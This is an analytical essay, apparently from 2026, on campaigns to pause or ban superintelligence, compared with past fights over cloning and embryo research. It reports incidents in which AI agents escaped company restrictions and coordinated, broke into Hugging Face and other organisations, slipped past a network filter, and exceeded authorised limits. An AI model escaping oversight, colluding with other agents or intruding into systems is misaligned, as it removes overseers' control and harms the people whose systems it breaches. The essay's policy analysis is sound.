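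Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. The signatories referred to "emerging risks", which a reader might take to mean models that hack other companies. Soares suspected that many of them really feared machines that would replace humanity as the most intelligent beings on Earth. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity had allowed so many people to sign. He is probably right, although legislators who read the letter quickly could miss how frightened some of its signatories were.

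### Sanders's ban

Bernie Sanders has also talked about AI replacing people, but he meant in their jobs. In a Senate speech in February 2026, he cited suggestions by Musk and Bill Gates that AI could replace most human labour (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). In March he drafted a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed safeguards. The bill's first finding concerns warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders (Sanders, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*).

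On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Under the bill, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

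Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a serious problem. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. The Future of Life Institute's much narrower definition requires a system to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Unless Sanders and Casar tighten the wording, their permanent ban could cover products that they probably intend only to regulate.

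*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, justified the bill by citing recent events. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents, it said, had got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. It also quoted messages between the agents, including "We should obey collective". The escape is much better evidence of danger than the wording of these messages, though the messages make good publicity.

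The stated aims that Sanders and Casar quoted from developers were promises to stop. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its systems went beyond what it could operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Quoting these promises is a strong use of an opponent's words, because the developers control the technology and anyone can compare their promises with their conduct. Anthropic had weakened its promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported at the time. But Sanders's office was unfair to say that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps, since OpenAI had suspended some of its training in August.

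### Who says that AI should replace us

Journalists have collected most of the recent examples. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

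Faggella told his audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity is carrying it like a torch, but a machine might carry it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine. If so, he thought we should consider letting it do that. The audience applauded loudly.

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* contains another set of remarks and draws on a *Wall Street Journal* essay. The headline is misleading, since most of the people quoted speak openly and say they would accept human extinction under some conditions, which is different from hoping for it.

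| Speaker | Remark | How we know | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution | Max Tegmark's recollection of a party in 2015 | Ran Google at the time; still a director and large shareholder of its parent company |
| Richard Sutton | If humans were really holding the universe back, their replacement "would be OK" | Newspaper interview | Turing Award winner; does not run a large laboratory |
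| Daniel Faggella | Machines may be better carriers of consciousness than humans | His own speech | Researches the market and organises events |
| Guillaume Verdon | His movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" | His own writing | Runs a start-up that is developing efficient computers |
| Unnamed researcher | He is "okay with it", on the cosmic level, if no humans survive | Conversation with Vox after the symposium | Works for a major AI company; seniority unknown |

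Page is the only person in the table who has clearly had the power to act on such a view, because Google had bought DeepMind the year before the party. But the evidence is other guests' memories of a conversation. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, and Tegmark's account agrees with his, so Page probably did say something like this. Neither man is a neutral witness, though, because Tegmark later campaigned for a pause and Musk became Google's competitor.

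Sutton developed much of the theory behind reinforcement learning, a method many laboratories use to train AI by rewarding success. That gives him influence over how people build AI, but not over when they stop. His remark is also conditional, so a person can agree that humans should give way if they are spoiling the universe and still think humans are nowhere near doing so.

Attending Faggella's symposium is weak evidence of successionism. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. Some other guests were transhumanists who wanted to preserve a version of humanity. The unnamed researcher is more worrying because he might be helping to build the systems in question, but he is only one guest at a drinks party, and nobody can check what he works on.

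Vox also overstates its evidence when it says that "tech heavyweights have come on board". The investor Marc Andreessen did list thinkers from Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism, among his "patron saints". But Sam Altman only told Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed, not a view on whether AI should replace humans.

### How campaigners use the remarks

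Musk has used Page's remark as evidence of Page's intentions. He has said that Page's attitude was one reason he helped found OpenAI in 2015, as a counterweight to Google. If so, the remark's largest practical effect was to add another competing AI developer. Musk may have been right to distrust Page, but distrust of one developer is as good a reason to build AI first as to stop everyone from building it.

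Émile Torres uses such views as evidence of where current work will lead. In comments on a page by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, Torres distinguished people who want AI to replace humanity from people who merely expect digital beings to dominate the future. Torres put Altman in the second group but argued that the difference matters little in practice, because once digital beings ran the world, biological humans would have no say in it and would eventually disappear. This is a serious argument about power that doesn't depend on what Altman wants. But by the same reasoning, almost anyone who expects very capable AI would count as a supporter of human extinction, including people trying to prevent it.

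Most campaigners use the remarks to contrast values, as the Declaration does. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark asks readers what kind of future they want, and he recounts the party, where Page's answer shows that people disagree about this. Neither Sutton nor Faggella speaks for the industry, and the Declaration, by using the word "fringe", doesn't imply that such people do.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

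Pope Leo XIV took a similar approach in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, published in May 2026. He wrote that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and that we have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox uses the sentence to illustrate a kind of humanism that welcomes technology for curing disease but not for augmenting the species. On that reading, Leo opposes the central aim of transhumanism as well as successionism, and would do so even if superintelligence were perfectly safe.

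Pope Leo does not oppose AI as such. In Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), the AI researcher Elham Tabassi noted that he calls it neither "inherently evil" nor neutral. He contrasts the Tower of Babel, which a few people directed, with the walls of Jerusalem, which families and communities rebuilt in sections. This is mostly a criticism of concentrated power, and a company could address that criticism without abandoning superintelligence. A representative of Anthropic sat beside him when he presented the encyclical. Tabassi did not expect the encyclical to lead to legislation. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, had signed the Statement on Superintelligence the previous October.

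### The successionists' replies

Faggella's defence is that tying all moral value to one species for ever would be parochial. This is reasonable, since a conscious machine could matter morally, but it does not follow that the machine should replace us. Parents can value a child's life without thinking they ought to die to make room for it. His argument also depends on the machine being conscious, and nobody knows how to test for that. If people handed over the world to a machine that felt nothing, they would end the consciousness they meant to pass on.

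This gives a careful successionist a strong reason to go slowly, and Faggella supports "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz quotes him warning against two extremes, international tyranny and the release of uncontrollable AI "in all directions". A campaigner who quotes him as an opponent of any slowdown would misrepresent him.

A reader of *Alignment and succession*, an online essay against successionism, argued that critics have misunderstood Faggella. According to another comment, it is illegitimate to rule out every form of successionism now, though people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. That position is sensible, but it favours waiting, because people who wait can still choose a successor later, unless they have already been replaced.

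The other common reply is that few developers hold these views. The evidence on both sides consists of personal impressions. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who knows many AI researchers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the number is small but that they occupy "stations of great influence". *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that the idea is more widespread, and that a large part of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently good AI successor to a future for our own descendants. The employees' letter suggests that the number may not matter much. If competition prevents companies from slowing down, they would keep racing even if every developer wanted humanity to survive.

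### Bostrom's case for speed

The most serious argument against a long pause comes from the transhumanist Nick Bostrom and is not about replacing anyone. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), he compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is mortality, which superintelligence might cure. In the paper, he considers mainly the interests of people already alive.

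A simple calculation shows why this favours speed. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence will either kill her or give her 1,000 healthy years. A 4% chance of survival gives her 40 expected years, so she breaks even at a 96% risk of death. Bostrom's models also include safety improving over time and people valuing additional years less, but in many of them a high risk is still worth accepting. The best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

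In his 2003 paper, Bostrom favoured even a very long delay and counted everyone who might ever live. The two papers reach such different conclusions largely because different people are counted in each.

Häggström, who signed the 2023 pause letter, said the thought of policymakers reading the new paper gave him nightmares. He thought most people would find such a calculation crazy and that somebody should at least ask their permission "before we set the world on fire". He also thought it was wishful thinking to put the risk of extinction as low as 1% or even 20%. A reader who was willing to accept 1% and seriously consider 20% asked for the calculation behind Häggström's own estimate. Häggström declined to give one, because the uncertainty was so large that the numbers would only be decoration. His answer was honest, but it leaves him with no way to persuade someone who starts from a lower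 figure.

The same reader's better objection to haste was that patients normally postpone an operation until surgeons can perform it safely. About 60 million people die every year, so delay does harm even without counting future generations. Whether to wait depends on how quickly the risk would fall during a pause, which can't be determined from the surgery comparison.

Bostrom's argument also doesn't support successionism. If superintelligent machines killed everyone alive today and then flourished, the result would be a disaster by his calculation.

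### Transhumanists on both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky has hoped for a posthuman future since the 1990s, but he now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. He did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he wrote in *Time* that developers should "shut it all down". In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises their argument. Yudkowsky still wants people to overcome their biological limits, and has suggested enhancing human intelligence first to give people a better chance of building a safe superintelligence later.

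He therefore supports the kind of enhancement that Leon Kass wanted to limit, and this support is part of his case for a halt. The Declaration's wording places him in the fringe that wants to alter humanity, yet he wants its superintelligence clause more than most signatories do. Torres puts him and Bostrom in the same pro-extinctionist camp because both hope for posthumans. But they now give nearly opposite advice about how fast to build AI, so their shared hope is a poor guide to their policies.

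Transhumanists also signed the employees' letter. One of them, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, looked forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and the end of death and disease, and promised to fight any permanent pause. Musk has repeatedly changed his position. He signed the 2023 letter and put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, but he also runs an AI company, and he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly to help humans merge with AI.

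Transhumanists who favour a halt usually say they support all technology except AI in general terms. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this exception will become harder to defend, because if AI that can do human work comes to drive most economic growth, stopping it would be like stopping technology altogether. The post compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison correctly suggests that a pause could be very expensive. But nobody thought electricity might permanently take control away from the people who generated it, and the Statement would still allow developers to build less capable AI.

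### Laws, the accord and the pauses

Congress had not passed a pause or a ban by the November 2026 elections. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law stops anyone from building superintelligence, and the justification for both is the danger of mass casualties and similar harms.

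On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The reported terms do not require anyone to slow down. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. That agreement is closer to the international effort the employees had requested.

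The laboratories' own pauses were more substantial, though they were also partial and short:

- **OpenAI, August.** After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company suspended part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- **Anthropic, August.** The company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.
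- **OpenAI, September.** The company paused most remaining work in which its most capable models use outside tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had slipped past a network filter during training. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.
- **OpenAI, October release.** The company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

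Meta also delayed a model, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security as the reasons. Companies have an incentive to describe their decisions favourably, but these explanations fit incidents that outsiders could partly check. Nobody at the companies said they were pausing because a colleague wanted humans to disappear.

Public alarm followed a similar pattern. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Such estimates are very uncertain, but a developer who admits that his own work could kill everyone is hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Campaigners can also quote him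 without proving that he wants extinction to happen.

The campaign's contribution to the pauses is hard to determine. Amodei signed the employees' letter in July and published his own call to "pace the frontier" on 12 September, and Altman agreed with him. But the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before the letter appeared, gave OpenAI an urgent reason of its own to stop. The companies also kept control over when to start again. OpenAI resumed its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and said it would end its September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

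## What the campaigns share and where they differ

The last column of this table gives the grounds on which legislators, officials or companies acted. These often differed from the harm that the campaigners had alleged.

| Campaign | Whose aims it quoted | Harm alleged | Demand | Result | Ground of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Kurzweil and Moravec | Extinction through self-copying machines | Give up the most dangerous parts of three technologies | A clause on superhuman AI in the 2003 nanotechnology Act | Societal concerns deserved study while research went ahead |
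| Kass on cloning, 1997–2005 | Established scientists such as Watson and Glass | Manufactured children and a slide into *Brave New World* | Ban all human cloning | No federal ban; bans in some states; a UN declaration that binds nobody | In Congress, deadlock over embryos; at the UN, dignity and the protection of life |
| Opponents of embryo research, 1996 onwards | Almost nobody | Destruction and sale of human life | Stop federal funding, patents and fetus farming | A yearly funding rider; Bush's funding rule until 2009; a permanent patent ban; a criminal law | The moral status of embryos and fetuses |
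| Center for Genetics and Society, and Annas, 2002 onwards | Watson, Silver and Stock | Genetic castes | Ban cloned and genetically modified children for good | No treaty; since 2015, a yearly rider that blocks trials of edited embryos | Safety and unsettled ethics |
| Fukuyama, 2002–2006 | Transhumanists as a group | Loss of equal rights | A regulator for reproductive technology | None | Deadlock over embryos |
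| Hawley, 2025–2026 | Julian Huxley and unnamed technologists | Rule by an elite; lost work and liberty | Inspection, liability and jobs reserved for humans | No law; a Senate committee approved his chatbot bill 22–0 | Harm to children |
| Ethics councils, 2023–2026 | Sam Altman, on merging with machines | Loss of human dignity and purpose | Advisory bodies | A private council; a bill in committee | A wish for moral discussion |
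| Campaign against superintelligence, 2023–2026 | Page and others, mostly outside the main appeals | Loss of control and extinction | A pause or a ban | No pause or ban in law; short, partial pauses by companies | Security incidents |

No result in the table depended on a quotation from someone who wanted posthumans or machine successors. Opponents of embryo research got several laws while quoting almost nobody, whereas Joy, who built his essay around Kurzweil and Moravec, got a clause about studying the problem. But eight campaigns are too few to prove anything, and the opponents of embryo research also asked for much less than Joy did.

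### Why some limits held

The limits that held might have lasted because people feared a posthuman future, because of abortion politics, or because few people wanted the forbidden techniques and nobody could perform them safely. Britain is a useful comparison because abortion matters much less in its politics. British law allows research on embryos, even cloned ones, but forbids clinics from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or edited embryo. Riders on American spending bills obstruct both the research and pregnancies with edited embryos.

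Abortion politics therefore probably explains what is peculiar to the United States: the ban on federal money for embryo research, the cutoff date in Bush's funding rule, and the Senate's failure to ban even reproductive cloning. Kass told Discover that people had come to see questions about killing as the main bioethical questions, partly because of how the abortion decisions came about in America. But abortion politics does not explain why both countries stop doctors from implanting edited embryos.

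Poor safety and weak demand explain the absence of cloned children much better than bans do. Most American states have never banned reproductive cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a child in any of them. The FDA's claim of authority may have deterred some clinics, but the technique's risks were surely a bigger deterrent. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by the method used to make Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to get two live infants. Few parents would accept those odds, or want a copy of somebody when IVF or a donor could give them a child.

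Limits were also much weaker where many people wanted the benefit. Within a few years, patients who wanted stem cell treatments had won $3 billion in funding from California, and majorities in both houses of Congress supported their cause. American clinics let parents choose among their embryos. The rider on edited embryos has lasted partly because few families want what it blocks.

The best evidence for the posthuman explanation comes from Europe. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants, and its official commentary describes the ultimate fear as the deliberate production of people with required characteristics. Kass told Discover that Europeans had written their concern for dignity into law after the Holocaust, while Americans had no public language for it outside religion. The convention shows that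 fear of engineered people can lead governments to act, but not that quoting transhumanists helped, since it predates the Center for Genetics and Society's collection of quotations by five years.

Legislators do not always give their real reasons. A congressman who dreaded a posthuman future might have talked about safety because he thought it would win more votes. If so, the dread had more influence than the record suggests, but he still judged safety the better public argument.

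In his 2018 retrospective for The New Atlantis, Levin offers a different kind of explanation for why these fights faded. Bush wanted to leave room for both medicine and moral limits, and Levin concludes that this position "was accommodated by luck". Scientists found another source of versatile cells, so Americans never had to make a final choice between patients and embryos. Although Levin had worked for Bush and admired his policy, he suspected that Americans would have chosen wrongly if forced. His explanation fits the evidence about demand, because researchers had much less reason to clone embryos once they could reprogramme skin cells.

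### Studies of technological restraint

Several researchers have studied technological restraint more broadly to see whether people could hold back AI. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies that governments delayed or dropped. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because technologies that were never built leave little trace, and people later assume that abandoned ones could never have worked.

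Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, when poor batteries would be enough to explain it. But he is careful about AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought AI met these conditions weakly or not at all.

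The public has since become more hostile to AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

Cloning appears often in this literature. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, cites it alongside biological and chemical weapons as a red line that works. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, counts cloning and genetic modification of humans among valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, even without a formal agreement to abstain. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

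AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, which a case passes only if somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because it would harm others. Reproductive cloning mostly fails this test. A clinic could charge parents a great deal, but a dead or deformed baby would ruin the clinic too. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait about twenty-five years for the clones to grow up, and they might choose other careers.

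Grace has better examples. She says the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A successful vaccine would have had a large market.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He finds that social norms can restrain valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Opponents keep citing memorable disasters, such as Fukushima, for decades.

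Korzekwa's main doubt about his cases is whether anyone could have captured the gains as profit. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little extra by delivering it two months sooner. He expects AI companies to find it easier to profit from the value they create than nuclear or geoengineering companies would.

### How AI differs from cloning

#### The money

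The AI campaigners are at a serious disadvantage because far more money is invested in the technology they oppose. Nobody was making much money from cloned embryos in 2001, and NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008. The Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026) cites an estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI data centres and power over five years. It puts American investment in internet infrastructure at just over $2.2 trillion across three decades. Investors on that scale can lobby, and workers and pension funds may come to depend on their success.

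AI pause advocates have an advantage that bioconservatives lacked. Kass complained to *Discover* that there were "no economic interests in favor of going slow". Some AI companies now have such an interest, because a leading company has less to lose from being cautious if its competitors have to be cautious too. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared standards, so that careful companies would not lose out. Phillips also reported that Dario Amodei said the same day that Anthropic would delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described the delay as a halt to developing Anthropic's most advanced models, which is more than Phillips reported. Companies like these may support rules that bind everyone, but they are unlikely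 to support a permanent ban.

#### Rivalry with China

A country that banned cloning lost nothing to countries that allowed it, but AI could determine who wins wars and who dominates markets. The Heritage Foundation therefore considers calls for a pause "at odds with" staying ahead of America's adversaries. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a global halt, acknowledges that the halt would mean giving up the American lead.

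*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question whether a pause goes against a country's interests. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first also loses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that the United States should show restraint for its own benefit.

The disagreement depends on how likely governments are to lose control of AI. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, a pause by both sides at 5, and losing control at −100. Even if it were sure to win, it should prefer the pause once the chance of losing control exceeds about 4.5 per cent. A government with the same values that thinks the chance is 1 per cent should race. The comparison also assumes that both sides keep to the pause, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that they have no reliable way to check this.

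Rivalry between the United States and China makes a pause harder. But because those two countries dominate AI, fewer governments have to agree at first than with the cloning treaty, which needed support from governments all over the world. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons without trusting each other. However, both understood what those weapons would do, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

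#### Substitutes

Reprogrammed cells gave patients another hope of treatment and scientists another line of research. A pause on the most powerful AI might also leave some substitutes, which would satisfy many customers. People could keep using today's models, and companies could build specialised systems that, for example, predict the shapes of proteins but cannot plan a cyberattack.

A less capable AI system would not satisfy someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing, or a general who wants a decisive advantage. Campaigners also cannot count on a lucky discovery like Shinya Yamanaka's. He had a clear target, which was to make cells that behaved like embryonic ones, and he could test whether he had succeeded. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI system that can do everything a superintelligence could do but never escapes control.

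#### Detection

Kass wanted to ban the creation of cloned embryos because he thought inspectors could not keep track of them afterwards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a very similar argument about AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A developer can also copy a finished model easily, and cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop the training of dangerous models, rather than try to control the models later.

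Governments can probably detect AI training more easily than cloning, which needs little more than eggs, a microscope and a skilled technician. A few factories make nearly all the best AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were doing, and Korzekwa points out that training a model may look much like updating a search engine.

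This advantage could disappear. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a job that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 in five years. Barnett has a reason to stress urgency, because he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but his warning does not depend on the highest estimates.

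Cloning was also easier to define than superintelligence. A prosecutor could ask whether someone had put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, but a law against superintelligence has to define it by what it could do. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem for its temporary pause by covering systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is easier to check, but it measures the computation used in training, not danger, and it will cover fewer dangerous systems as methods improve.

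#### What people are afraid of

Kass and Fukuyama mostly feared what would happen if enhancement worked. Their opponents wanted it to work, so quoting their hopes at least identified a real disagreement. Campaigners against superintelligence mostly fear that developers will fail to control it. That could happen even if every developer meant well, so the campaigners' argument does not depend on finding anyone who wants humans to disappear.

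Bernie Sanders relied on this fear in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had said it was "conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Sanders used the remark as an expert's warning, and Hinton signed the Statement on Superintelligence, though the words alone could be mistaken for a successionist's hope.

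Transhumanists and bishops can both fear losing control of AI, so this fear can support a broader alliance. But it has the same weakness that Kass saw in a cloning ban based only on safety. If developers convinced most scientists that they could control superintelligence, campaigners who disliked it for other reasons would have to make a new case against it.

#### Political parties

In 2001 a Republican president, most House Republicans and 63 Democrats supported the cloning ban, whereas progressives now lead the campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Compact notes that liberals distrusted the Kass Council, but that left-wing politicians are now more likely than others to want moratoria on AI. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that a pause and a ban should top their agenda on the first day.

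Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but a majority alone will not be enough. Sam Brownback never got the sixty votes he needed for a cloning ban, and Bush vetoed stem cell bills that had majorities in both houses. President Trump could also veto a bill, since one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard.

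The Heritage Foundation observes that few opinions about AI divide along the usual left-right lines. This gives campaigners an opportunity that Kass lacked, because legislators were already divided over abortion when they voted on embryos. But the opportunity may not last if Democrats make a ban their party's cause and Republicans oppose it for that reason.

### The case for encouragement

AI campaigners can cite the modest limits on embryo research, which have lasted much longer than expected. Congress has renewed the rider on embryo research funding every year since 1996, and the rider on edited embryos survived a change of control in the House. Members who could not have agreed on a permanent law about embryos found it easier to leave an existing condition in a spending bill. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence might therefore do better to ask first for a one-year limit on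 a specific kind of training.

The alliances are encouraging too. Senators who disagreed about abortion all voted against fetus farming, and Hawley has similarly found Democratic partners for his AI bills by focusing them on harms that both parties recognise.

Failed proposals can also influence later debate. People still say "Brave New World" when they hear about edited babies, and the new AI ethics council took up Kass's phrase about repugnance almost thirty years after he coined it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a similar effect from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed, but it widened the range of ideas that people could take seriously.

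Even a temporary limit can be worthwhile, because a few years would matter a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to control AI. Grace complains that people treat a delay as worthless if it cannot last forever.

The rider on edited embryos binds private companies because they need the FDA's permission for a trial, and Congress stopped the agency from giving it. No federal agency has to approve the training of an AI model, so a similar rider would have nothing to block. Congress would first have to create a licence, which is one purpose of the new department in the Sanders–Casar bill.

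### The case for a warning

Congress never banned reproductive cloning, even though nearly every member opposed it, nobody had made a fortune from it and no foreign rival was ahead. The ban failed because both sides tied it to research on embryos, and legislators could easily do something similar with AI. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a pause, a ban and a new department, while the Senate's negotiators have tied powers over unsafe models to what happens to state laws, so a member who supports one part can vote against the whole because of another.

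Public anger may also be about something other than superintelligence. Giella reported that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November, a result Sanders called an unmistakable message. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower count, about 33 of 45, and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that gets cheaper power and a quieter building may have no remaining objection to superintelligence. Attention can also fade. By 2018, Levin found it almost strange that bioethics had once dominated national politics. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) complained that policymakers, journalists and the public had paid too little attention to scientists' recent success in cloning human embryos, although this was the step Kass had tried to prevent.

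Most of the limits that held disappointed few voters and threatened no large industry, and in the case of stem cells, scientists found a way around them. A halt to advanced AI would cause large losses from the first day, and those losses would grow as more people came to rely on the technology.

Most importantly, Congress could fail to legislate on cloning without much harm, because cloning was too difficult and too unpopular for anyone to use. One cloned child would have been a tragedy for that child and perhaps a scandal, but legislators could still have acted the following year. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If he is right, AI rules that still allowed occasional accidents, as nuclear power rules have, would not be good enough.
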